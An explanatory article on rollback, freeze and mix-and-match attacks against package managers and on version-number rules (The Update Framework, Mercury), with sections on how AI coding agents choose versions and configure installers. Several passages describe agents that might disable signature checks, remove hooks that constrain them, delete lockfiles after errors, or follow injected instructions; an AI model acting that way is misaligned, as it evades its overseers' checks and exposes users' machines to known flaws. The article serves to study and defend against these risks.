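# Rollback attacks and update security rules for autonomous agents

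## Software updates, package managers and the agents that run them

A digital signature on a piece of software proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is still the right version to install. A release signed three years ago still passes this check if the computer trusts the publisher's key, even if the publisher has since issued a fix for a serious flaw in it. In a rollback attack, an attacker exploits this gap to make a computer accept an old release with publicly known flaws. Freeze attacks, which hide new updates, and mix-and-match attacks, which combine files from different dates, exploit the same gap.

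The gap matters more now that AI agents choose versions, run installers and edit the settings that govern updates. They often choose an old release even when nobody is attacking them.

### What a signature covers

A publisher signs software with a private key, which stays secret, and freely distributes a public key for checking the signatures. Both keys are very long numbers. Signing also relies on a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents in such a way that nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. Hash functions can become less secure as people find ways to attack them. *All about secure apt*, Debian's guide to its Linux package manager, recounts that apt first relied on a hash function called MD5, for which people later learned to construct pairs of files with the same hash.

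*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that a signature guarantees that the code has not changed and confirms who controlled it when it was signed. Both are facts about the past, so later events do not change them.

npm is the main package system for JavaScript. According to its *About registry signatures*, the signature on a package covers its name, version number and hash. All three stay the same for an existing release when a better version comes out.

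A safe update therefore needs more than a valid signature. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a widely cited specification for update systems, lists three requirements for a secure system: it learns of the latest updates promptly, it downloads the correct files, and it causes no harm by checking for or downloading them. A signature helps with the second requirement, which the framework calls integrity, but not with the first, which it calls freshness.

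### The libfoo repository

A package is a named, versioned bundle of software that a program called a package manager downloads and installs. A registry is a server that publishes packages; PyPI is the best-known one for Python. A registry's repository consists of the packages it holds and the files that describe them.

In this example, a repository holds two packages, a program named app and a library named libfoo. A library is code that other programs use, and app 2.0 needs libfoo to run. Release 1.4 of libfoo has a security flaw. Its developers fix the flaw in release 1.5 and announce it publicly, which makes 1.4 a known-vulnerable version. app 2.0 can run with either release.

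The registry also publishes metadata, which consists of signed files that list the packages that exist, with their versions and hashes. Every time the list changes, the registry increases a counter in the metadata and signs the files again.

| Metadata version | Packages listed |
|---|---|
| 40 | app 2.0, libfoo 1.4 |
| 41 | app 2.0, libfoo 1.4, libfoo 1.5 |

Libfoo's developers choose its release versions, 1.4 and 1.5, while the registry separately numbers its metadata versions, 40 and 41. Metadata version 41 still lists libfoo 1.4, because registries for programming languages usually keep old releases available so that existing projects continue to work. A computer can therefore hold the newest metadata and still install the flawed libfoo 1.4. Metadata version 40 has a valid signature but doesn't list libfoo 1.5, so a computer that holds only that version can't learn from it that 1.5 exists.

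Signing a list of package hashes instead of each package greatly reduces the number of signatures needed. The Update Framework and Debian both work this way. In Debian, one signature covers a top-level file containing the hash of a package list, which contains the hash of each package. Debian removes the package maintainer's signature after verifying an upload, according to the manual page of APT, Debian's package manager. The user receives the archive's signature, which identifies the archive, rather than the maintainer, as the publisher.

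Many users download only from a mirror, a copy of the main server that someone else runs. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), the founding study of attacks on package managers, reported that all but two of the popular distributions relied on official mirrors that outside organisations hosted. A mirror's operator does not usually hold the signing key and only copies files that the main repository has already signed.

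The project that uses libfoo declares the packages it depends on in a manifest, which is a file called `package.json` for npm and `requirements.txt` for many Python projects. A declaration such as `libfoo==1.4` is a pin, which admits only that exact version, while `libfoo>=1.4` is a range, which also admits libfoo 1.5. There is often also a lockfile, which records what the package manager actually picked. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation lists the main fields, which are the exact version, the address the package came from and its hash. With these, later installs produce the same set of packages on every machine, even if newer releases have appeared. But a lockfile written the day before the fix will keep installing libfoo 1.4, which still passes the hash check, until someone updates the lockfile.

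### One ordinary install

Suppose a developer wants to install app 2.0 and there is no attacker. The steps from the request to running code are roughly as follows, with notes in italics where someone chooses a version or a source.

1. The developer writes `app==2.0` in the manifest and starts the package manager. *The developer chooses the package and its version.*
2. The package manager looks up the address of its registry or mirror. It came with a default address, which a company administrator may have replaced, and an option typed with the command can often override both. *Whoever set the address last chooses the source.*
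3. The package manager downloads the metadata and checks the signature against a list of trusted public keys. Debian systems arrive with the archive's key already in place. A user who adds another registry must also add its key, and from then on, as Debian points out, the machine trusts everything which that key signs. *Whoever filled the list chooses which publishers count.*
4. The package manager works out what else app needs, a process called dependency resolution. If the machine already has a suitable libfoo, the need is met and nothing happens. If a lockfile names a release, that release wins. Otherwise the package manager picks one from the metadata, normally the newest that fits: libfoo 1.5 under metadata version 41, or 1.4 under version 40. *The version of libfoo depends on an earlier install, an earlier lockfile or a built-in rule. Nobody typed it.*
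5. The package manager downloads both packages, computes their hashes and compares them with the metadata. Nobody chooses anything here. If a hash fails to match, the install stops.
6. The package manager unpacks the files and, in many systems, runs code that came inside them. On Linux, as Cappos and colleagues stress, the system's package manager does this as the superuser, the account with unlimited rights.
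7. The package manager records the outcome in the lockfile. *Today's choice of version becomes the starting point for the next install.*

Real systems are often less strict. According to the *Secure installs* page of its documentation, pip, the standard Python installer, does not check for remote tampering by default, and installing a package involves running arbitrary code from it. Users have to turn on a stricter mode, which compares each download with hashes stored in `requirements.txt`.

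Even with every check switched on, the hash in step 5 only confirms that the package matches the choices made in steps 1 to 4. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes an agent-run install as a chain of delegations from the developer to the agent to the project's files to the registry. No one at any link in that chain compares the package's name, source or version with what the developer intended. A person running the install by hand sometimes made that comparison by accident, by noticing an odd address before pressing Enter.

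### Agents and their authority

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle an agent follows. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `pip install app==2.0`. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Bolin observes that the main product is often the changes made on the machine, which the final message only describes.

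Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that an agent in Claude Code can run any command the user could run, including package managers. The agent can therefore make every choice marked in the list above in the user's place.

Package authority is the power to decide which packages, in which versions, a machine or project receives. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent exercises it. The agent can edit the manifest directly, as a developer would in a text editor, or run a package manager command that installs the package and updates the manifest. The method can affect which version is installed. The command `npm install react` specifies no version, so npm fetches the latest release of the react package. If the command includes a version after the name, npm installs and records that one, even if a newer release exists. Some systems allow only direct editing.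 GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, has no install command, so somebody has to type a version into a file.

Configuration authority is the power to change a package manager's registry addresses, its list of trusted keys, and its update settings, such as whether it checks signatures or installs updates automatically. An agent that wrongly picks libfoo 1.4 harms one project, but an agent that sets the wrong registry address for a machine changes the source of every later install there, including those that people run by hand.

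Authority to run a package manager is separate in principle from authority to configure it, but command-line options can change its settings. pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds a second registry for a single install, and it can also be set in `requirements.txt`. Debian's package manager accepts `--allow-unauthenticated`, which turns off the signature check. An agent allowed to run the installer therefore also has much of the authority to configure it, unless something restricts the options it can use.

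How much an agent can do without asking the user depends on the harness. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those that look risky. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but according to Anthropic's *Best practices* page, these copies do not capture changes made by shell commands. A user who rewinds the session can therefore restore the old manifest but still have libfoo 1.4 installed, and its install code will already have run.

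### Invariants and advice

An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every change, regardless of who asks for the change or why. One example is "The libfoo on this machine is release 1.5 or later." A program can test this by comparing two version numbers. It will reject libfoo 1.4 whether the agent has a good reason to want it, such as a test that fails under 1.5, or is following a request that a stranger planted in a file it read. Ignoring motives is the strength of an invariant, but it also means that the invariant will sometimes block a change that a sensible person would have allowed.

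Advice is text in the model's prompt. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, recommends telling coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues cite this line as too weak because a model may read it and still declare an old version. Many teams keep such lines in an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of each session. Anthropic describes its version of this file as "context rather than enforced configuration".

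Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. The model follows instructions most of the time, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions (prompt injection). When a long conversation outgrows the available space, the harness also replaces it with a summary, which may omit early details.

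"Never install libfoo below 1.5" is advice when it sits in an instruction file. The same rule becomes an invariant when a program outside the model tests every change against it and rejects those that fail. That program can run as a hook, which is code that the harness always runs at a fixed point, such as before a command. But hooks are also configuration, and Anthropic's documentation encourages users to ask the agent to write them. An agent with enough authority over configuration could remove the check that constrains it, so the list of conditions has to protect the checks as well as the packages.

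Which conditions, then, should hold every time an agent installs a package or changes a setting, however good its reasons sound?

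## How rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks work

Many rules in today's update systems exist because of attacks that require no stolen key or forged signature. Cappos and colleagues described these attacks in 2008 and found weaknesses in all ten package managers they tested. Agents that run installers depend on the same downloads as people do, so they are vulnerable to the same attacks.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

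The study assumed an attacker who can answer a package manager's requests. The attacker might run a mirror, sit on the network between the client and the server (a man in the middle), or corrupt the address lookups that direct the client to its server. From any of these positions, the attacker can send any files they like, but they cannot sign anything new because they hold no key that the client trusts.

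In 2008, attackers could get old signed packages and metadata from the many outdated mirrors that still offered them, and could read in public change logs which flaws later releases had fixed. The study assumed that the attacker could exploit some of those old releases but knew of no flaw in any current one. It also assumed that users had switched on every signature check their package manager offered, which favours the defenders. The attacker also does not know in advance which package a client will request.

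### The attacks on the libfoo repository

In the example repository, metadata version 40 lists app 2.0 and the flawed libfoo 1.4, and version 41 adds the repaired libfoo 1.5.

For a rollback attack, suppose a machine received metadata version 41 yesterday but has neither package installed. Today its owner requests app 2.0, and the request reaches a mirror that the attacker runs.

1. The client asks for the current metadata, and the attacker sends version 40.
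2. The client checks the signature. The registry really did sign version 40, so the check passes.
3. app needs libfoo, so the client looks for the newest libfoo on the list and finds 1.4.
4. The attacker sends the genuine libfoo 1.4, whose hash matches the list.
5. The client installs it, and the attacker can now use the flaw that the developers announced when they released 1.5.

The only sign of trouble was that version 40 arrived after version 41. Of the ten package managers, only Stork, a research system, checked for this. The University of Arizona's web page *Attacks on Package Managers* explains that a client using any of the others would accept a list from the previous year even if it had received an up-to-date one the day before.

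In a freeze attack, the machine starts with current metadata, version 40, and has libfoo 1.4 installed. The registry then publishes version 41, but the attacker keeps answering every request with version 40. The signature is valid and the version number has not fallen, so even a client that refuses older metadata finds nothing wrong. It reports that no updates are available, and libfoo 1.4 stays on the machine for as long as the attacker can answer its requests. The attacker needs to copy the repository only once and does not need an archive. The Arizona page gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. An earlier Debian version had a security flaw, and a mirror could keep a client on that version by returning the old list.

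Samuel and Cappos (2009) acknowledge in *Package managers still vulnerable* that rollback and freeze attacks are the same thing to a cryptographer. They kept separate names because the obvious fix, having the client refuse any metadata older than the last it received, stops rollback attacks but not freeze attacks.

In both attacks, the attacker can only present the repository as it stood on a single date. Suppose that metadata version 30 listed app 1.9, which had a flaw, and libfoo 1.3, which had none. By version 40, app 2.0 had fixed that flaw, but libfoo 1.4 had introduced another. The attacker can serve the flawed app by using version 30 or the flawed libfoo by using version 40, but cannot serve both because no version of the metadata lists them together.

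In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines signed files from different dates. This works when the registry signs a separate file for each package. For example, the attacker sends app's file from one date with libfoo's file from another. Both pass the signature check because each signature covers only its own file. The client then installs app 1.9 with libfoo 1.4, a pair that the registry never offered together. This helps an attacker who cannot predict what a client will request, because they can offer a vulnerable release of every package that ever had one.

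The study also covered two cruder attacks. In an extraneous-dependencies attack, the attacker rewrites unsigned metadata so that app appears to need another package with a known flaw, and everyone who installs app also gets the flawed package. In an endless-data attack, the attacker answers a request with a file that never ends. YUM, the package manager of Red Hat and Fedora, kept writing such a file until the disk was full, then exited without an error message and left the file there. A full disk can stop a machine's logging and corrupt its databases. The Update Framework now also lists the fast-forward attack, which raises a version counter so high that genuine later updates look like rollbacks.

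### Four signing designs

How much an attacker could do depended mainly on what the publisher signed. In the strongest of the four designs, the publisher signed the root metadata, a small top-level file that holds the hashes of the package lists.

| What the publisher signs | Package managers in 2008 | What an attacker could get installed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Any software, including the attacker's own |
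| Each package | YUM, urpmi | Any old signed release, alongside whatever the user requested |
| Package metadata | Portage, Stork | Portage: old releases from different dates. Stork: old releases from one date |
| Root metadata | APT, APT-RPM, YaST | Old releases from one date |

YUM and urpmi were more vulnerable than their reliance on package signatures alone would explain. Each signed package listed its own dependencies, but neither program compared that list with the unsigned one it had downloaded earlier, so extraneous dependency attacks worked against them. Stork kept the hashes of all the packages in one signed file with a timestamp, so an attacker could freeze it but could not roll it back or combine packages from different dates. APT, APT-RPM and YaST already had a timestamp in their root metadata and needed only to compare it with the previous one to prevent rollback, but they never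 did.

All ten were vulnerable to freeze and endless data attacks. No signing design prevents a freeze attack by itself, because the attacker sends files that were correct when the registry signed them.

### How easily an attacker could get a mirror

The researchers invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator called Jeremy Martin, and leased a server for $200 a month. They applied to run official mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE, which are Linux distributions, or ready-made versions of the operating system. All five accepted, and according to Samuel and Cappos, none required more than an email announcing the mirror. Thousands of machines contacted the mirrors, including military and government computers. The researchers sent them only genuine files and tested the attacks on their own systems.

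Fedora also let a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses, and machines in that range would then use the mirror by default. An attacker could use this to target one country or organisation, and hide from Fedora's checks by claiming a range that excluded the machines running them.

To estimate how many clients such a mirror could compromise, Cappos and colleagues combined 13 days of package requests at their CentOS mirror with a year's history of 3,020 CentOS packages in 58,165 versions. They had no reliable list of which old versions an attacker could exploit, so they picked 25 at random and counted the clients whose requests would have exposed them under each signing design. Over the 13 days, around 900 clients would have been exposed if the attacker could mix versions from different dates, and under 500 if the attacker had to choose a single date. With weak or missing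 signatures, the count was roughly four times the mix-and-match figure, because nearly any install would then expose the client. Overall, the study estimates that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise 150 to 1,500 clients a week.

These numbers are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many victims an attack would have. The researchers used the same CentOS traffic to represent every package manager and left out any extra protection that a distribution had added. The request log also did not distinguish new installs from updates, which inflates the rollback figures. Other choices lowered the estimate. The researchers counted a whole office behind one internet address as one client, and they assumed that an attacker would pick packages at random, while a real attacker would look for flaws in popular ones.

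They signed the root metadata, rejected any copy older than the last one received, and added an expiry date to counter freeze attacks. They also kept a second signature on each package or its metadata, since people sometimes need to check a package they got from outside the repository. They built this into Stork and measured an overhead of 2–5%. Under their assumptions, a malicious mirror could then compromise no clients.

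### New installs and machines built afresh

The study notes that most package managers would not replace an installed package with an older one, so a replayed list worked against new installs but not against updates. Samuel and Cappos explain that, when updating, a package manager looks for a higher version number than the one installed. If an attacker replays metadata version 40, a machine that already has libfoo 1.5 finds nothing to install, but a machine without libfoo gets 1.4.

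That was somewhat reassuring in 2008, when a typical server ran for years and accumulated its software gradually. It is much less reassuring for build servers and disposable containers, the temporary environments where many coding agents work. These start from a stored image each time, so most of what they install counts as new. They may also have no record of the metadata that the previous machine received. Without that record, even a client that refuses older metadata has nothing to compare version 40 with, so the attacker gets another chance at every build.

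Sending version 40 to such a machine is not strictly a rollback under The Update Framework's definition, which depends on what the client has already seen. The protection has to come from outside the machine, and a lockfile provides part of it. If the project's lockfile names libfoo 1.5 and the attacker serves only the files from version 40's date, the install fails with an error instead of silently installing 1.4. An agent that responds to the error by deleting the lockfile and trying again would install 1.4.

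### The distributions' objections

Debian users objected that the study overstated their risk. Debian publishes its security fixes on a separate server, and nhippi (2008), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out in *Study: Attacks on package managers* that no third party mirrors it. A malicious mirror can send a client the old list with libfoo 1.4, but the client also checks Debian's own server, finds 1.5 there and installs the higher version.

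Cappos (2008), in *Debian security*, largely agreed, writing that the separate server protected most users with default settings from rollback and freeze attacks but left gaps. Clients did not authenticate the server, so a man in the middle could impersonate it. If the server was unreachable, the client carried on without it, and a mirror could replay old security files in its place. Some popular tools for choosing a faster mirror also removed the security server from the client's list, probably without the user noticing.

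Two months after the study appeared, Debian developers conceded in *Bug#499897* (2008) that Debian had "very little to offer" against an attacker who directs a victim to an outdated copy of the security archive. In a Debian mailing list message (2010), a contributor still maintained that suppressing security updates was the only attack from the study that would work against Debian. That seems a fair summary of where the argument ended, but the attack is serious because a machine that never receives security updates becomes easier to break into over time.

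In LWN's *Comments on "Study: Attacks on package managers"* (2008), a CentOS supporter accused the researchers of ignoring several mechanisms that reduced any one mirror's influence on YUM in CentOS. The study had allowed for some of them. CentOS spread a client's requests over many mirrors, which made it harder to present a consistent old snapshot. It also checked that its mirrors were current, but Cappos replied that he could probably identify the checking machines in his own mirror's logs. A malicious mirror could then send current files to those machines and old ones to everyone else.

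### What has been fixed

In June 2010, a change by Kalnischkies (2010) made APT reject expired metadata, which defended it against freeze attacks and closed the Debian bug. YUM's developers had added support for signed root metadata within weeks of the study, but Samuel and Cappos warned that this protected nobody until the distributions began signing it.

That warning still applies. Ubuntu's clients use APT, which can check expiry dates only if the archive supplies them. APT developer Michael Vogt asked for this in *Please support Valid-Until in release files for security.ubuntu.com*, proposing that Ubuntu re-sign its security metadata regularly even when it had nothing new to publish. Ubuntu's bug tracker lists the request as confirmed, but with low importance and nobody assigned.

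Arch Linux is further behind. *Official repositories should be signed* (Fotengauer-Malinovskiy, 2015) reported that the owner of an Arch mirror could hold back any package or make users install an old one. Arch still does not sign its package lists, according to *Sign medium impact artifacts*, its plan for fixing this. Under the plan, users would at first have to opt in to checking the signatures. Arch Linux's *Update on Valve sponsored work in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the signing system was still being built in early 2026.

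Freezes also happen by accident. Linux Journal's *Ubuntu Update Backlog* describes a 36-minute outage of Ubuntu's central servers that left some mirrors out of date for hours or days. To a client, a lagging mirror looks the same as a hostile one, so it is hard to set an alarm that people will take seriously.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In its draft guidance, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists replayed metadata and freeze attacks among the current threats to software updates. It gives the hijacking of the text editor Notepad++ as an example of an attack at the stage where a client checks for updates. Attackers redirected selected users' update traffic to their own servers. The 2008 study assumed attackers in this position, but ENISA does not report that the Notepad++ attackers replayed old signed files.

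Attackers in that position often have something more useful to send than an old release. In October 2026, *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reported that someone had repeatedly tampered with a backup program for short periods, so that its users received new malware. The following month, APT's maintainers repaired a flaw worse than a rollback. When APT retried a download, an attacker who controlled the client's unencrypted web traffic could replace an already verified package and run code with full rights on the machine (*Debian and Ubuntu APT Flaw Lets MitM Attackers Swap Verified Packages*, The Hacker News, 2026). *Уязвимость в пакетном менеджере APT* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian-language report, adds that default installations had been vulnerable since Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04, and that a compromised mirror would have been enough to carry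 out the attack.

Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 popular package managers against a compromised repository that inserted malicious code into legitimate packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded, and fewer than half used lockfiles that checked for tampering by default. Without such checks, an attacker can send altered code and doesn't need to find an old release with an exploitable flaw. Attackers have more reason to use rollback once signature and hash checks work, so it may well become more common as package managers improve.

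The clearest recent rollback weaknesses are in software built to prevent rollback attacks. go-tuf, a client for The Update Framework, was supposed to compare the version of each new metadata file with the last version it had trusted. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI-related vulnerabilities, it compared the new version with zero instead, so the check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw, which dates from 2022.

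In March 2025, AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0* (2025) disclosed related faults in tough, Amazon's own client. The client could miss a rollback when a repository had delegated some of its packages to separate signers. In another case, it detected the rollback and rejected the file but still saved a copy, which could make it reject genuine updates later.

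## Version numbers that may only rise

A client stores the version number of the newest metadata it has trusted and refuses anything older. Both go-tuf and tough got this check wrong. Engineers call a version number monotonic if the client never lets it decrease. The rule protects a machine that has already received metadata version 41 from being rolled back to earlier metadata. It does much less for a machine that has lost the stored number, and it doesn't stop anyone from choosing libfoo 1.4 from an up-to-date list.

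### The comparison, step by step

The Update Framework specification gives the procedure for the timestamp, a small signed file that a client downloads first to check whether anything has changed. Suppose the client has stored version *s* and now downloads version *v*.

1. The client checks the signatures on the new file against the keys it trusts. If they fail, it discards the file and stops.
2. The client compares the versions. If *v* < *s*, it discards the file, stops and reports a possible rollback attack. If *v* = *s*, nothing has changed, and it stops without an error. If *v* > *s*, or if it has no stored version, it carries on.
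3. The client checks the expiry date. If the file has expired, it discards the file and reports a possible freeze attack.
4. The client writes the new file to disk, and *v* becomes the *s* of the next update.

If the machine has stored version 41 and a mirror sends version 40, the update stops at step 2, even though the signature is genuine. The machine gets no updates from that mirror, but stopping also keeps it from installing libfoo 1.4.

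The client makes a similar comparison for the files that list the packages. Another signed file, the snapshot, gives the current version number of each of these files. The client rejects a new snapshot if any of those numbers has fallen or if any file has disappeared. If files were allowed to disappear, an attacker who could sign snapshots could drop libfoo's file from one snapshot and bring it back in the next with a lower version number. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) reports that the container platforms Docker and Flynn keep deleted projects in the snapshot for this reason.

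Programmers can get even this short procedure wrong. *CVE-2022-29173 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database's record of GitHub's advisory GHSA-66x3-6cw3-v5gj, describes two errors in go-tuf. The client ignored its stored metadata for every file except the root metadata, so it compared new version numbers with zero. It also did part of step 4 too early, saving some files as trusted before checking the versions of the files they referred to. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10, and upgrading was the only remedy.

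An honest registry only sends rising version numbers, so a client that fails to reject lower ones behaves exactly like a correct client until somebody attacks it. To find the fault, a tester has to send the client an old file with a valid signature and see whether the client rejects it.

The faults in tough were narrower. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tough package*, the client compared versions for the main package list and missed rollbacks only in delegated lists. OSV's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025) adds that the client saved the timestamp it had rejected, which could block updates until someone cleared the cache. GitLab's list for 2026 includes another gap, in the expiry, hash and length checks for delegated files.

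### Root metadata, one version at a time

In The Update Framework, root metadata is the file that lists the trusted keys for every role, including those for root metadata itself, whereas the 2008 study used the term for a top-level file of hashes. The framework's root metadata follows a stricter rule, under which a client that has version N will accept only version N+1 next. The new file needs enough signatures from the keys listed in version N and enough from those listed in version N+1.

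A client must update root metadata one version at a time because the keys can change between versions. Suppose root version 3 lists key A, version 4 replaces it with key B, and version 5 replaces that with key C. Version 4 carries signatures from keys A and B, and version 5 carries signatures from keys B and C. A client that still has version 3 trusts only key A, so it cannot verify version 5 directly. But it can use key A to verify version 4, which lists key B, and then use key B to verify version 5. With ordinary metadata, a client that has been offline for a month can go straight from version 41 to version 57, because the same keys normally sign both.

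The registry must therefore keep every root version available. Only the latest must be unexpired, because the client uses the earlier ones just to reach it. Clients also cap the number of steps in one update. The Update Framework suggests a limit of 1,024. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a 2026 specification for distributing an open-source toolset, has the client stop after 32 and prompt the user to try again. AWS disclosed that the tough client also didn't validate the root version number, so an attacker could change which version it fetched.

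### Clients with no stored number, or the wrong one

On first contact, a client has no earlier version number to compare against at step 2, so version 40 passes if it has not expired. The attacker still can't substitute their own keys, because the client must come with a trusted copy of the root metadata.

A fresh container makes first contact with the registry every time it starts, unless the stored metadata is part of its image or sits on a persistent disk. Kuppusamy and colleagues suggest including a recent snapshot with the package manager. If a team builds an image when the registry has reached version 41, every container made from that image will refuse version 40. But the number stored in the image never advances, so six months later, when the registry may have reached version 90, each new container still starts from 41 and accepts any unexpired version from 41 up.

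Kuppusamy and colleagues also designed a way for out-of-date clients to catch up. Administrators would sign a snapshot at least once a month with keys they keep offline, and a client would refuse any version number lower than the one in that snapshot. Docker and Flynn left this out because managing separate offline keys seemed like too much work, and because of some concern that an administrator would forget to sign on time and make users think they were under attack.

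Restoring a disk image also restores the old version counter stored on it. A machine that had reached version 41 and is restored from a version 39 backup will accept version 40. The restored disk has no record of version 41, so that number survives only if it is also stored elsewhere, such as in a hardware counter.

Cleaning up a disk can have a similar effect. Morphir's specification forbids cleanups from removing the trusted root metadata, but it treats stored timestamps and snapshots as disposable copies. Deleting them also deletes the version numbers that would reveal a replay. The main remaining limit on an attacker is then the expiry date, which for Morphir's official timestamp is at most 24 hours away.

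A device's stored version number can also be too high. In *Failed to update Director metadata*, Lloyd asked Toradex, which makes small computers for industrial devices, why a third of a fleet still rejected an update after five attempts. The devices reported a "Rollback attempt". One failing device had stored version 13, while one that had updated successfully was at version 10.

Toradex staff thought someone had registered the failing devices twice. The server treated them as new and restarted their numbering at 1, but one component on each device kept its old, higher number. Each further update raised the server's number by one, and by the eleventh attempt only 4% of the devices were still failing, which fits that explanation. Lloyd had also seen timeouts and other problems with no clear cause, so the double registration may not account for every failure.

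The staff suggested either sending updates until the server's version number exceeded the stored one or deleting the stored file on each device. Deleting the file is quicker, but it would also let a real rollback attack through, and such an attack produces the same error message. An agent told to install the update could find the deletion advice on the forum and follow it during an attack.

Numbering updates by the current time would avoid some of these false alarms, because a server that had lost its records would still issue a higher number than before, provided its clock was right. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) allows this, and requires that the number always rise and never wrap round to zero.

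### Packages that nobody has installed yet

So far the attacker has been able to replay old files but not sign new ones. Mercury, a system built by Kuppusamy and colleagues, addresses a stronger attacker who has broken into the registry and can use the keys stored there. This attacker can sign a new snapshot that has a higher version number but points to old package files. The client can detect this only if it has stored a version number for each package.

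On registries such as PyPI, developers can sign their own release list, a metadata file with the hashes of one package's releases. The attacker can't forge this file because the developers keep their keys off the registry. The file has its own version number, so a client that already has libfoo's release list can refuse an older one. But the client has no earlier list to compare against for a package it might install later, so The Update Framework originally had each client download the release lists of every project on the registry and fetch them again whenever they changed. For PyPI, this would have made each user download two to three times the size of an average package every month.

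Mercury's snapshot instead contains only the version number of each release list, under a single signature from the registry. The client checks that no version number is lower than in the previous snapshot, and that any release list it downloads has exactly the version given in the new one.

Suppose version 7 of libfoo's release list contained only release 1.4, and version 8 added 1.5. The client has a snapshot that lists version 8. If the attacker signs a new snapshot that lists version 7, the first check fails because the number has fallen. If the attacker leaves the number at 8 but sends the old release list, the second check fails. The attacker can still roll libfoo back to any version published since the client's last visit, because the client's stored number is only as recent as that visit.

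Kuppusamy and colleagues estimated the overhead from a month of PyPI downloads in spring 2014, which included almost 70 million requests from 1.2 million internet addresses. The registry had about 59,000 projects by the end of the month, and the average package was 660 KB. The percentages below compare the size of the metadata with that average.

| What the client downloads | First visit | Return after a month |
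|---|---|---|
| Only the requested package's release list | 0.6 KB (0.1%) | 0.02 KB (0.003%) |
| Mercury: all version numbers | 319 KB (48%) | 23 KB (3.5%) |
| Mercury with hashes added | 2.4 MB (360%) | 156 KB (24%) |
| A separately signed version file for every project | 7.6 MB (1,152%) | 1.1 MB (171%) |
| The release list of every project | 20 MB (3,092%) | 2.1 MB (320%) |

The option that uses the least bandwidth leaves users open to rollback attacks on anything they have not yet installed. Mercury prevents these attacks for returning users with little extra bandwidth, partly because the client downloads only the differences between the old snapshot and the new one. Signing a separate version file for each project still uses a lot of bandwidth because signatures hardly compress.

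Mercury saves less bandwidth on temporary machines, which repeat the first-visit download every time. If every user in the log had been new, Mercury would have added 17% to PyPI's traffic for packages, compared with 1,067% for downloading every release list. Kuppusamy and colleagues consider that assumption accurate for automated build systems, and it also fits agents that start in a fresh container. They project that the first download would be larger than an average package once the registry had more than about 256,000 projects.

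Without the hashes, an attacker who controls a mirror and has stolen a few developers' keys could replace a release list with a forged one bearing the same version number. Adding hashes prevents this but makes the metadata about seven times as large. The Update Framework has since adopted Mercury's design, requiring version numbers in its snapshots and making hashes optional.

### Fast-forward attacks and recovery

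A client that trusts the registry's key for version numbers is vulnerable to the fast-forward attack. An attacker who controls the key signs a snapshot that gives version 1,000,000 for libfoo's release list. The number has risen, so the client stores it. The genuine release list is version 8, which doesn't match, so the client refuses to install libfoo. When the administrators regain control and publish a correct snapshot with version 9, the number has fallen from 1,000,000, so the client reports a rollback attack.

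Kuppusamy and colleagues regard a falsely high version number as much less serious than a rollback. It only blocks installs, and an attacker who controls the registry could do that anyway by refusing to send files. The damage would last only if clients had no safe way to discard the false number.

To recover, the administrators first restore the registry from an offline backup made before the break-in. They then issue new root metadata, signed with offline keys, that replaces the stolen keys. When a client receives new root metadata that changes the timestamp or snapshot keys, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot and downloads new ones. In the PyPI estimate, this download was 320 KB per user.

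The deletion leaves the client with no version number to compare against, as on first contact. An attacker still can't replay an old timestamp or snapshot, because the client no longer trusts the stolen keys that signed them. If someone deletes the stored files by hand without replacing any keys, the client has no such protection and would accept metadata version 40 again if it had not expired.

### An up-to-date list still offers old releases

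A package manager can install a flawed release even when every check works as designed. Suppose a machine has stored metadata version 41, no attacker controls the mirror, and an agent requests `libfoo==1.4`, which is flawed. The timestamp is current, and no version number has fallen. Version 41 still lists libfoo 1.4, and the downloaded file matches its hash, so the package manager installs it.

This is not a rollback attack under the framework's definition, because nobody has tricked the client. The client has information about libfoo 1.5 but has received a request for 1.4. The specification calls the files that the framework distributes "opaque", meaning the framework doesn't interpret their contents. Publishers can attach further signed information to each file, such as a release version or a list of dependencies, but the framework leaves it to the package manager to act on that information.

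The monotonic rule ensures that whoever chooses a release has a reasonably current list to choose from. Keeping libfoo 1.4 off the machine requires a separate rule called a version floor, which sets the lowest release version of a package that a machine or project will accept. With a floor of 1.5 for libfoo, the package manager would reject `libfoo==1.4` no matter how recent the metadata was.

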